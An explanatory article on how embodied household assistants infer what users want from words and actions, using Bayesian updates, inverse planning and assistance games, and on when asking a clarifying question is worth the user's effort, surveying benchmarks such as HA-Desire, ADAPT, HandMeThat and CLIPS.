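# How an embodied assistant infers what a user wants and decides when to ask

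## What the user wants, what the assistant knows, and the two ways to err

An embodied assistant is a robot, or an agent in a simulated home, that perceives a scene and acts in it to help a user. People at home seldom give detailed orders that specify, for example, which box to move to which shelf, though much work on robot planning assumes that users do. They leave out what seems obvious or what they have not thought about yet, and the assistant has to infer the rest, ask about it, or guess.

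*From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HA-Desire, a simulated home for studying the hints users give about what they want. In one example, a user tells a household assistant to prepare an afternoon snack. The user wants exactly two of ten items: cupcake, wine, milk, cereal, chips, apple, juice, pudding, cream buns and chocolate syrup. When the assistant asks which, the user says only "something sweet and crunchy". Each user has a hidden profile that sets hunger, thirst and fondness for sweets, fruit and alcohol at one of three levels. A language model picks the two items to fit that profile, and the assistant sees neither the profile nor the picks.

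### Instruction, desire and goal

The instruction is what the user says, here "Prepare an afternoon snack." The desire is what the user wants and why it appeals to them, for example something sweet because they have a sweet tooth. The goal is a concrete state of the world that would satisfy the desire, such as the cupcake and the chips being on the coffee table. The assistant observes only the instruction, so it must infer the latent desire and goal.

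*Find What You Want* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who first has a demand, then thinks of an object that would meet it, and finally asks for that object. The second step can fail if the person thinks of an object that isn't available. A thirsty guest in a friend's house, for example, may ask for a bottle of water when there is none, although tea or apple juice would have done. The paper therefore gives its simulated agent the demand itself, "I am thirsty", and accepts any object that meets it. The same object can also meet several demands.

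So an assistant that knows the desire perfectly may still not know the goal. Two users with the same profile in HA-Desire can want different pairs, because the language model that chooses the pair is designed to vary its choices. The two set-ups also grade the assistant differently, which affects whether it should ask anything. In the thirst task, tea is as good as water, so an assistant that has understood the thirst doesn't need to ask more. In the snack task, an assistant loses points for bringing pudding to a user who had the cupcake in mind, even if it understood that the user has a sweet tooth. How particular real users are presumably falls between these two cases and varies from day to day.

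A vague wish is also a different problem from an ambiguous reference. When someone says "bring me the cup" in a room with three cups, they have a particular cup in mind, but the word "cup" doesn't identify which one. The cups differ in ways that both parties can see, so a question about colour may well be enough to identify the right one. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) addresses this problem. Its robot lists the visible attributes of the candidates, asks about the one that best combines narrowing the set with being easy to answer, and repeats until one object remains. This method doesn't suit the snack request, because what the user is in the mood for is not a visible property of any item, and some of the items may be behind a cupboard door.

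A request can leave out more than the object. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) sorts ambiguous requests to service robots by whether they leave open which object, which place or direction, or what kind of help the user means. For example, a university receptionist who says "Hey robot, assist the student" leaves open the kind of help. The system suggested escorting the student to the washroom, based on the receptionist's past requests.

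### Belief, and how a hint changes it

The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the goals the user may have. Ten items make 45 possible pairs, and an assistant with no reason to favour any of them starts with 1/45 on each. Bayes' rule gives the update. For each candidate goal, take its old probability, multiply by how likely a user with that goal would be to say or do what this user just said or did, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

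$$b'(g) = \frac{b(g)\,P(u \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} b(g')\,P(u \mid g')}$$

Here $g$ is a candidate goal, $b(g)$ its old probability, $b'(g)$ its new one, and $u$ the user's words or action.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Four items count as sweet (cupcake, pudding, cream buns, chocolate syrup) and three as crunchy (cereal, chips, apple), so twelve pairs have one item from each group. Suppose a user who wants one of these pairs would say "sweet and crunchy" 40 percent of the time, and any other user would say it 2 percent of the time. After the hint, the combined probability of the twelve pairs rises from 27 percent to 88 percent. Wine with milk remains possible, but its probability falls from about 2.2 percent to 0.4 percent.

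The substantive assumptions are all in the likelihoods, $P(u \mid g)$. If the assistant took the hint to mean a single item that is both sweet and crunchy, the same arithmetic would favor the apple or the cereal, which may well be the wrong snack. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, that is, on what they would have done had they wanted something else.

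Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, in bits:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{g} b(g)\,\log_2 b(g)$$

Entropy is zero when one goal is certain, and for equally likely candidates it is the base-two logarithm of their number. The 45 pairs start at about 5.5 bits, and the hint lowers this to 4.3 with the invented numbers. A yes/no answer removes at most one bit on average, because at best it cuts the probability in half. No plan of only yes/no questions can guarantee finding the pair in fewer than six questions.

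"Is either of them a drink?" removes almost a full bit, since 24 of the 45 pairs contain wine, milk or juice and 21 do not. "Are both of them sweet?" removes a little under 0.6 bits on average. A yes would leave only 6 of the 45 pairs, or 2.6 bits, a drop of nearly three bits, but the much likelier no would leave 39 pairs, or 5.3 bits. The one-bit limit doesn't apply to answers in the user's own words, which is a good reason to allow them.

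Entropy does not measure how much a mistake matters, though. A belief split evenly between pudding and cream buns has one bit of entropy, and so does a belief split evenly between juice and wine, but confusing juice with wine is much worse for a user who does not drink.

### One game with a hidden reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the assistance game, which takes stakes into account. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which the human observes and the robot does not. Both know the prior distribution of $\theta$, and the best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. In the snack case, $\theta$ would specify the two items.

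A robot can share a person's reward without sharing their tastes. If it watches someone every morning, it can learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Its objective is still the person's reward, and watching them changes its belief about what that reward is.

Under this definition, asking, watching and acting are options in one decision problem. A question takes a moment of the user's time and makes the assistant's belief about what they want more precise. Watching which cupboard the user opens requires nothing from them, but the assistant may take a while to learn much. Fetching the apple may earn reward directly, and the user's reaction is informative either way. The assistant compares these options by the total reward it expects to follow from each, with no separate rule for when to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee lesson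 in which the human shows where the spare supplies are, while the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol does and tries making a first cup, which may be undrinkable.

They also proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The hidden state combines the state of the world with the value of $\theta$. At least one of the best strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief, so the robot can in principle discard the record of past interactions and keep the probabilities that make up its belief.

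Such games are hard to solve. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds $10^{400}$. A simulated human player working alone completed about 71 percent of the target house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80 percent, and the player needed only 158 actions. In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke a single block, the assistant inferred the intended height without having asked about it and removed the other extra blocks.

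Two of the assumptions are questionable. The assistant needs a model of how people behave given what they want, and if that model is poor, the assistant can solve the game well and still help poorly. The definition also assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start and that it stays fixed, but someone who vaguely wants a snack may not have chosen anything yet. Letting $\theta$ stand for the desire instead of the pair partly fixes this, since several pairs can then earn the reward.

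Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the game to conversation. Their reward is the value of the final outcome minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. Because the burden of interruption is measured in the same units as the task, the assistant can judge a question by its value of information, the expected improvement from acting after the answer instead of now.

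### Asking too little and asking too much

HA-Desire's scoring measures the first error. When the user wants two items, each correct item adds half a point and each wrong one subtracts a quarter. An assistant that asks nothing and fetches two items at random has an expected score of −0.2, which is worse than fetching nothing. If it knows that both wanted items are among the four sweet ones, its expected score rises to +0.25, and if it knows exactly which two are wanted, it scores a full point. Fetching an item raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above one in three.

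Those penalties are mild. The assistant can put an unwanted apple back in the bowl, but it can't undo frying eggs in butter for someone who avoids dairy.

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests an assistant on cooking tasks in a text-based simulated home. The assistant receives instructions such as "prepare an omelet for breakfast", but the user also has preferences that the instruction does not mention, such as non-dairy milk, herbs on the eggs, and drinks before food. On average, five or six of these preferences apply to each task. An assistant running on the language model Llama 3.1-70B satisfied about 28 percent of the preferences when it was not allowed to ask questions. When the same model was free to ask, it asked only two or three questions per task and satisfied 34 percent. An assistant that had to ask before every action satisfied 51 to 52 percent with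 about 22 questions, and one that knew the preferences in advance satisfied 65.5 percent.

Staying silent therefore hurts performance here, but the assistant that always asked still scored about 14 points below the informed one. It also asked some questions, such as "Is the stove set to medium heat?", that it could have answered by checking the stove. Patel and colleagues call 22 questions impractical and overwhelming. Besides taking up the user's time, questions like the one about the stove make the user do the assistant's work. An assistant could also read out the whole list of snacks for the user to pick from. HA-Desire prevents this by instructing its simulated user not to confirm any guess that names too many items, and to become less willing to talk with each encounter.

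Extra questions can even do harm. Terashima and colleagues warn that people give wrong or uncertain answers to questions they find hard, which then call for more questions. Asking many questions also helps less than one might expect. On the ADAPT tasks, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also running on Llama 3.1-70B, roughly matched the always-asking assistant with an eleventh of the questions, and beat it by about 6 points once it had examples of other users' preferences.

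So neither "always ask" nor "never ask" is a safe default. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how uncertain the assistant is about what the user wants, how bad the likely mistake would be, and how easily the user could fix it afterwards. An assistant that never asks ruins the omelette, while one that always asks pesters the user who has just said "the cupcake and the chips, please". If the user will correct a wrong attempt with little effort, trying something may be the easiest way to find out what they want.

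By default, language models seem inclined not to ask clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues partly attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. Rating one reply at a time favours a confident answer over a question. Using more computation when the model is answering does not fix this by itself. In a question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications once its reasoning effort was above the low setting.

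### Why simulated users answer most of the questions

In most of these experiments the user is a program, usually a language model, that has a hidden goal and answers the assistant's questions. HA-Desire uses GPT-4o as the simulated user. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash, with a personal profile and a first instruction that deliberately omits the target object. The model also receives a running text summary of what the robot has seen, because it cannot see the robot's camera feed.

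Researchers need to know what the user wanted to score an assistant, and with a simulated user they wrote it down beforehand. They can also test every method on the same user. ADAPT has 16 such personas and 128 combinations of persona and task, with a small program to check each preference. Few real households would agree to that many breakfast trials.

A simulated user cannot supply real impatience, which in HA-Desire amounts to a few lines in a prompt. Checks against people are limited. Human annotators agreed with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but these involved factual questions, not housework. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with real Minecraft players, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with it than alone.

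## Inferring the goal from what a person says and does

The snack request gave the assistant only words to interpret. An assistant that shares a kitchen with the user can also watch what they do, and Bayes' rule handles both kinds of evidence the same way. For each candidate goal, the assistant multiplies the starting probability by the likelihoods of the action it saw and the words it heard, then divides by the total as before.

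Suppose tea, soup and cereal start out equally likely. The user takes a bowl from the cupboard and asks for "something to heat this in". With invented likelihoods, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Tea | Soup | Cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of taking a bowl | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of the request | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Product of the two likelihoods | 0.030 | 0.480 | 0.045 |
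| Belief afterwards | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The bowl alone would have made cereal slightly more likely than soup, at 50 percent against 44. The request alone would have left tea at 32 percent. Only the ratios within a row affect the result. The bowl favours cereal over soup by only nine to eight, while the request favours soup over cereal by twelve to one. The bowl is useful mainly as strong evidence against tea.

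Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the action and the words are independent given the user's goal. That is doubtful even in this example, because "this" presumably refers to something the user is holding or looking at, and a soup eater who had already taken a saucepan would have no reason to ask for one. It is safer to estimate how likely the words are given both the goal and what the user has done so far. Long runs of actions cause the same problem. A user who takes a bowl, a spoon and a napkin has mostly acted on a single decision to sit down and eat, so an assistant that treats these as three independent clues will become too confident.

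Dividing by the total can also hide a bad list of candidates. Suppose the list contains only tea, cereal and soup, but the user wants to hang a picture and takes a hammer out of a drawer. Someone who wanted tea or cereal would do this perhaps one time in a thousand, and someone who wanted soup, two times in a thousand. After the division, soup has a probability of 50 percent, although none of the three goals explains the hammer. Adding a catch-all candidate, "something else", can reveal the problem. If it starts at 10 percent and gives the hammer a likelihood of 5 percent, it rises to about 81 percent. The assistant then has good reason to think its list is wrong, though it still can't tell which goal to add.

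### Inverse planning: from actions to goals

For actions, inverse planning derives the likelihoods from the assumption that people pursue what they want in a roughly efficient way. It looks for the goal that would make the observed actions sensible, reversing ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it efficiently. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented the idea in a simple animated world. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared several versions of it with people's judgements.

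The likelihood of an action depends on how much it would cost someone with that goal:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of reaching goal $g$ from situation $s$ if the person begins with action $a$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the best action. With $\beta = 2$, an action that makes the trip one unit longer is about a seventh as likely as the best action. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 60 percent as likely. With $\beta = 0$, people act at random, so an observer learns nothing about their goals from watching them.

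A builder who uses this formula doesn't need recordings of many people making soup, because the costs follow from the layout of the room and what each action does. If someone moves the bowls to another cupboard, the costs change, and so do the likelihoods.

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall, which had a gap in some versions. Each of the 99 animations paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on a route that served two goals equally well, they rated those goals about equally likely. They settled on one once the dot took a step that suited only that goal.

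The actions a person passes up are also evidence of their goal. A dot that went around a solid wall could easily be heading for the goal on the far side. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to that goal, participants who saw the same detour thought the goal much less likely. Similarly, a user who walks past the fridge on the way to the cupboard has given some evidence that they don't want milk.

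People also do things that fit no single efficient route. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Under a model in which each person has one fixed goal, this can only be explained as erratic behaviour, represented by a low $\beta$. The researchers also tested a model in which people can change goals along the way, a model in which they can have subgoals, such as posting a letter before going home, and a crude rule based only on the latest move. The model with changeable goals came closest to participants' ratings in the first experiment. It fit best with a 25 percent chance of a goal change after each action, which means that older evidence quickly loses weight.

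The choice among these versions affects what an assistant should do. Suppose a user opens the fridge, closes it and goes to the cereal cupboard. They may have given up on leftovers, or they may have checked that there was milk before getting the cereal out. In the first case the assistant should ignore the fridge, and in the second it should fetch the milk.

The assumption of rough rationality allows for any amount of random error, since $\beta$ can be low, but it does not allow for systematic errors. If a user drinks tea from a bowl every morning, no value of $\beta$ will lead the assistant to infer from the bowl that they want tea. The maze model also assumes that the person can see everything. Real users sometimes open the wrong cupboard because they misremember where the bowls are, and an assistant that assumes they know what is in each cupboard will infer that they wanted whatever was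 inside. Baker and colleagues sketched a more general scheme that covers mistaken beliefs as well as goals, but they did not build it.

### Adding words: the user as a partner with a plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to users who speak. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that the user has a plan for both parties, carries out their own part, and puts some of the assistant's part into words. For example, a user who wants a gem from behind a locked door might plan to walk to the door while the assistant fetches the key, and say only "Can you pass me the red key?"

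The inference has four steps.

1. For every candidate goal, a planner estimates the cost of reaching it through each combination of user and assistant actions. The formula for inverse planning, now applied to joint actions, turns these costs into a plan that favours cheap combinations. Since nobody knows how careful the user is, CLIPS considers several values of $\beta$.
2. For every plan, CLIPS works out what the user might want to say. It runs the plan forward for some steps, keeps the notable actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and draws a small random selection of them. The result is a command in a formal notation, roughly "you hand me key 1, where key 1 is blue".
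3. A language model scores how likely the user's actual words are as a rendering of that command. Its prompt contains a few examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences.
4. CLIPS multiplies the likelihoods of the user's actions and words, and normalises over all the goals and plans.

Several commands could lie behind the same words, so the third step adds up over them. With $u$ for the words, $c$ for a command and $\pi$ for a plan:

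$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi)$$

CLIPS uses the language model only to assess whether a sentence is a plausible way to phrase a given command, not to infer what the user wants. It also assumes that actions and words are independent given the plan and the current situation, which is easier to believe than independence given only the goal.

The assistant has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Each hypothetical plan includes a part for the assistant, but comparing that part with what the assistant has done would be misleading, because the assistant chose its actions without knowing the user's plan. If it stood still while watching and counted that as evidence, it would conclude that the user wanted something that required no help.

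To decide what to do, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(a)$$

The action with the highest expected savings is often not the one that serves the most likely goal. In the earlier example, after the user has taken the bowl but before they have spoken, cereal is 50 percent likely and soup 44 percent. Suppose that fetching the cereal box would save a cereal eater 20 seconds, fetching a saucepan would save a soup eater 20 seconds, and fetching a spoon would save either of them 12. The spoon has the highest expected savings, at 11.3 seconds, compared with 10 for the box and 8.9 for the saucepan. Similarly, in one of the test problems, a user asks for a red door to be opened when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems the user may want.

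Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a puzzle game, where the goals are four gems behind coloured doors. They also tested it on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible tasks, such as setting a table. In one household problem, the user puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the user needs three of each. In the following table, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms of help that it chose.

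| Method | Probability given to the true goal (puzzle / household) | Precision and recall of help, puzzle | Precision and recall of help, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.87, 1.00 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.90, 0.83 | 0.59, 0.96 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.43, 0.40 | 0.61, 0.84 |
| Literal instruction following (better version) | – | 0.65, 0.54 | 0.64, 0.70 |
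| GPT-4V | 0.29 / – | 0.39, 0.37 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 / – | 0.83, 0.85 | – |

With four gems, a random guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the user's actions alone were barely informative in the puzzle. They became useful when combined with the user's request, which narrowed the possibilities. The direction the user was walking then settled much of what was left. With the other methods, the pair needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long in the puzzle and 1.30 to 1.48 times as long in the household.

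One hundred people in the United States each judged 15 of the puzzle problems, choosing which gems the user probably wanted and how the robot could best help. CLIPS's goal inferences correlated with their average ratings at 0.93, and its choices of help at 0.96. A typical participant's ratings correlated with the average at 0.85 and 0.87, so CLIPS matched the average more closely than most participants did. The correlations for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, were 0.10 and 0.11. It saw a single final picture with no worked examples, and it is a 2023 model, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models.

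These are strong results, but the test somewhat favored CLIPS. The user it helped was a program that followed a joint plan to the true goal, much as CLIPS assumes users do. The human participants watched and judged but never gave the assistant a command. CLIPS also enumerates every goal, plan and command, which is feasible for a dozen goals but not for thousands. It cannot ask questions either. Its rule for choosing actions scores each one as if the true goal would become known immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to gaining information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name clarifying questions as a natural extension.

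### When a language model supplies all the likelihoods

CLIPS uses a planner to evaluate actions and a language model only to evaluate words. Writing a planner for every household is a lot of work, and later systems use the language model for more of the inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences, reasons through the situation from the person's point of view, and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a human and a robot look at the same construction from different sides, and the robot has to infer which structure the human is aiming for. A language model first predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal, then rates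 how well the observed actions match those predictions.

The ratings take the place of likelihoods in Bayes' rule, but they aren't guaranteed to behave like likelihoods. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes transcripts from block-stacking puzzles. In one, the model was given a single move and assigned every candidate goal the same likelihood, on the grounds that one action was too little to go on. In another, it was given three moves that built a tower, and it picked the right goal. Waiting for several actions is a mistake in this setting, because even one action is evidence to the extent that its likelihood differs between goals. In the kitchen example, taking a bowl is eight or nine times as likely for soup or cereal as for tea, and an assistant that scores the three equally discards that evidence.

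Overconfident scores cause a different problem, because they can stop an assistant from asking a question when it should. Suppose a language model returns the squares of the correct likelihoods for "something to heat this in". The probability of soup then rises from 86 to 96 percent, and that of cereal drops from 8 percent to below 1. Soup still comes first, so an assistant that always acts on its best guess would behave the same. But an assistant that asks whenever it is less than 90 percent sure would skip a question it would have asked with the correct likelihoods.

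With this sort of problem in mind, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, which have learned only to predict text, because their probabilities were more spread out. A builder can test any model's scores by collecting cases in which the assistant gave a goal a probability of about 80 percent and counting how often that goal was correct.

### Learning to predict the intention: HandMeThat and FISER

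Another approach skips Bayes' rule and trains a network to predict the intention directly. The main test for it is *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022), a benchmark set in a text-based home. It has 10,000 episodes, and each scene has 14 locations and typically more than 200 movable objects. The goals come from 69 templates of everyday household tasks, which yield over 300,000 distinct tasks, too many to list as CLIPS does.

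In each episode, a simulated user works towards a hidden goal, stops partway and asks the assistant for something. In one example, the user wants to slice and bottle fruit and has moved it from the fridge to the countertop. The user then asks, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" The table holds a rag, a knife and a cooked burger, and the user means the knife.

The program that plays the user follows an optimal plan. When it stops, it chooses what to ask for by weighing the steps saved against the number of descriptive words required:

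$$P(m) \propto e^{\,3U(m) - 1.5\,c(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the request the user has in mind, $U$ is the average number of steps it would save and $c$ is the number of descriptors in it. "The knife in the sink" saves three steps and has two descriptors, for a score of 6. "Something in the sink" saves one step on average and has one descriptor, for a score of 1.5. The user is therefore about 90 times as likely to have the first request in mind as the second. The program then shortens the request by predicting how a sensible listener would interpret each possible wording and choosing a brief one that the listener should still understand. The result may be as short as "bring me that".

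The episodes fall into four levels of difficulty. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. At Level 2, several objects fit the words, but knowing the user's goal is enough to pick out the right one. Level 3 requires thought about why the user chose those words. If the sofa holds the only coat in the room and one of the room's many books, "could you pass that from the sofa?" probably refers to the book, because someone who wanted the coat could have asked for "the coat". At Level 4, the request remains ambiguous even after considering the user's goal and choice of words. For example, any fruit would complete the picnic, but the user would like an apple.

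Human players also did worse on the harder levels. With the whole scene visible and one try, they succeeded in 92, 80, 36 and 16 percent of episodes on the four levels, with 25 episodes per level. Part of the difficulty on Level 3 is an artefact of the simulated user, which chooses words as if the listener already knew the overall goal and so sometimes leaves out details that a real listener would need.

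Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum also trained a neural network to imitate expert demonstrations, then tested it with and without the user's true intention. The network saw only the objects around it. Without the intention, it succeeded in 10, 4 and 5 percent of episodes on Levels 2 to 4. When it received the exact request the user had in mind, it reached 16, 11 and 13 percent, which more than doubled its success on the hardest levels, 3 and 4. Giving it the user's overall goal helped less, and the Level 2 score fell to 8 percent. Even with the exact request, the network failed in most episodes, which suggests that much of its difficulty lay in carrying out the request.

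*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats inferring the user's intention and acting on it as separate problems. In its method, FISER, a small network with about five million parameters first predicts the concrete task the user means for the robot, such as handing over a particular book. It then chooses actions using the predicted task in place of the vague instruction. An optional earlier step predicts the part of the user's own plan that the request serves, expressed as a simple statement such as "all books inside the box". The networks learn these steps from episodes labelled with the true answers.

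The next table gives success rates in percent on version 2 of HandMeThat, with the whole scene visible and a single try. "Together" means that task prediction and action selection were trained in one process, and "separately" means that each was trained on its own.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, actions only | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
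| + robot's task, trained together | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| + robot's task, trained separately | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| + user's plan, trained separately | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with task-specific hints | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, + robot's task | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Human players | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The headline comparison is between the plain network, which averages about 52 percent, and the best version of FISER, which averages 64.5 percent. These differ in both the intention step and the separate training, but the first two rows isolate the intention step. It added 18 points on Level 2, 11 on Level 3 and 3 on Level 4, but lowered the score by about 3 points on Level 1, where there is nothing to infer. The same pattern appears when GPT-4 Turbo has to name the robot's task before acting. The whole gain on Level 1 comes from separate training.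 Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that working out what someone wants and planning movements need different internal representations, so training them together harms both.

Also predicting the user's plan raised the Level 4 score by 8 points, did not change the scores on Levels 2 and 3, and lowered the Level 1 score by 17 points. For GPT-4 Turbo, it made little difference on any level. An assistant that gets many clear orders would do better without this step, or with a way to skip it when the order is clear.

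FISER scores higher than the human players on Levels 3 and 4, which is suspicious. A Level 4 request doesn't contain enough information to identify the object, so a high score there must come from knowing what this simulated user tends to ask for. The network had seen many of the simulator's episodes in training, and the people had not. This is a legitimate skill, and a robot that had lived with a family for a year would have something like it, but it won't transfer to another family. One of GPT-4 Turbo's errors also shows that scores depend on knowing the simulator. It gave a radish to a user who was making soup, because some soups contain radishes. Many cooks would have accepted the radish, but it counted as a failure because no goal in the benchmark connects radishes with soup.

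GPT-4 Turbo struggled when the scene contained irrelevant objects. Wan, Wu and colleagues used the true goal to identify and remove these objects, and the model's success rate rose as they removed more, reaching a little under 85 percent when only relevant objects remained. GPT-4 Turbo is an older model, but the experiment shows how much an assistant could gain from identifying irrelevant objects without being told the goal.

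### When nobody can list the goals in advance

HandMeThat has hundreds of thousands of goals, all generated from 69 templates, but users' goals are not limited to templates. Someone planning a cake may begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only when asked that it must be dairy-free. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that people often form such preferences during the conversation, so the complete goal may not exist at the start. They therefore replace the assistance game's single hidden parameter with a set of goals that can be added, removed or changed, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has met.

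Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to keep a list of possible goals in plain English, rather than trying to solve this game exactly. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals that fit what the user has said, including goals the user may well have but hasn't mentioned. It removes sets that have become irrelevant or unreasonable and ranks the rest. The assistant then acts on the sets it considers certain enough or keeps talking about the others. A placeholder for "other" goals always stays on the list, and the model selects it when nothing else fits. The placeholder serves the same purpose as the "something else" candidate in the hammer example, with the advantage that the model can then propose new goals.

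There are two ways of ranking. The simple one asks the language model which set is most likely. The other presents the sets in pairs, asks which of the two better represents what the user wants, and keeps score. A win earns two points, while sets that tie share a smaller win or loss. With $w$ points for wins and $l$ for losses, the set's estimated win rate is

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. A set counts as certain enough when the distribution's average is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins meet both thresholds, with an average of 7/8 and a variance of about 0.012.

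However, a win rate is not the probability that a goal is right. The probabilities of competing goals must sum to one, but their win rates need not, since two differently worded versions of the same wish can both win nearly all their comparisons. A poor goal can also have a high win rate if the alternatives are worse. And the variance falls as the language model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. The thresholds may work well in practice for deciding when to act, but a builder should not use the win rate or its variance in a calculation that requires the probability of each goal.

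Pairwise comparison ranked candidate answers very well, but only when the right answer was sure to be among them. Ma and colleagues tested it on 30 multiple-choice questions. When they supplied four rewordings of each of the five answers as candidates, it ranked the right answer first every time. Asking a language model for the best option, or for a probability for each, succeeded in 56 to 63 percent of cases. When the model generated the candidates itself, the right answer could be missing, and pairwise comparison fell to 33 percent. It then had no clear advantage over the other methods, which scored between 27 and 37 percent. These were quiz questions, but the result seems likely to carry over to household requests, so a builder with limited time should improve how candidates are generated before improving how they are ranked.

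GOOD did help in a simulated home, where the robot had to serve users whose profiles included preferences such as warm, filling breakfasts or an uncluttered desk. GPT-4o-mini played the users and had instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. On four of these profiles, human raters gave the robot's actions 63 percent of the available marks with pairwise ranking and 62 percent with the simple ranking. An assistant that had the whole conversation but no list of goals got 44 percent. The raters also scored GOOD's conversations higher, at 87 and 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for the other assistant.

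Most of the evaluation used a language model as judge, and its scores agreed with those of the human raters less well than the summary figures suggest. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of scores for the robot's actions, but that figure matches the correlation across just three averages, one for each method. The judge scored pairwise ranking 28 points higher than the simple version, while the human raters scored them almost the same. Both scored keeping a list of goals higher than not keeping one.

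Because of the list, GOOD makes more calls to the language model and its conversations usually run for more rounds, so some of the improvement may come from asking the user more. GOOD also infers goals from the dialogue alone. BALI, the method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), uses the user's actions as well, so it can learn from what the user does with the bowl before the user speaks.

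## Using inferred desires to rule out irrelevant actions

An assistant with a good idea of what the user wants still has to choose an action, and there are far more possible actions in a home than a planner can evaluate. In a HandMeThat scene with 200 movable objects and 14 locations, carrying any object to any location gives about 2,800 possible errands, and there are nearly 8 million ways to do two in a row. Almost none of these would help a user who wants a snack. If the assistant considers only ten snack items and one coffee table to put them on, ten errands remain, with 90 ways to do two in a row.

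An action filter removes irrelevant actions before planning starts. For a planner that searches through sequences of actions, the savings multiply with each step it looks ahead, which is also why BALI prunes its search tree. A language model that picks from a written list of options doesn't search this way, but irrelevant options still seem to distract it, as they did GPT-4 Turbo on HandMeThat. In that test, though, the researchers knew the true goal when they removed the irrelevant objects. An assistant has to infer the goal, and if it infers the wrong one, the filter may remove what the user wanted.

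Relevance is also hard to define. The filter has to keep actions that make a useful action possible or show where something is, such as opening a cupboard that may contain the cupcake. Other actions serve unstated wishes. For example, a filter that checks only for relevance to a sweet or crunchy snack would rule out turning off a kitchen tap that the user left running. A sensible builder would exempt some actions from the filter, including those that prevent damage and those that tell the user something.

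### How FAMER narrows the options

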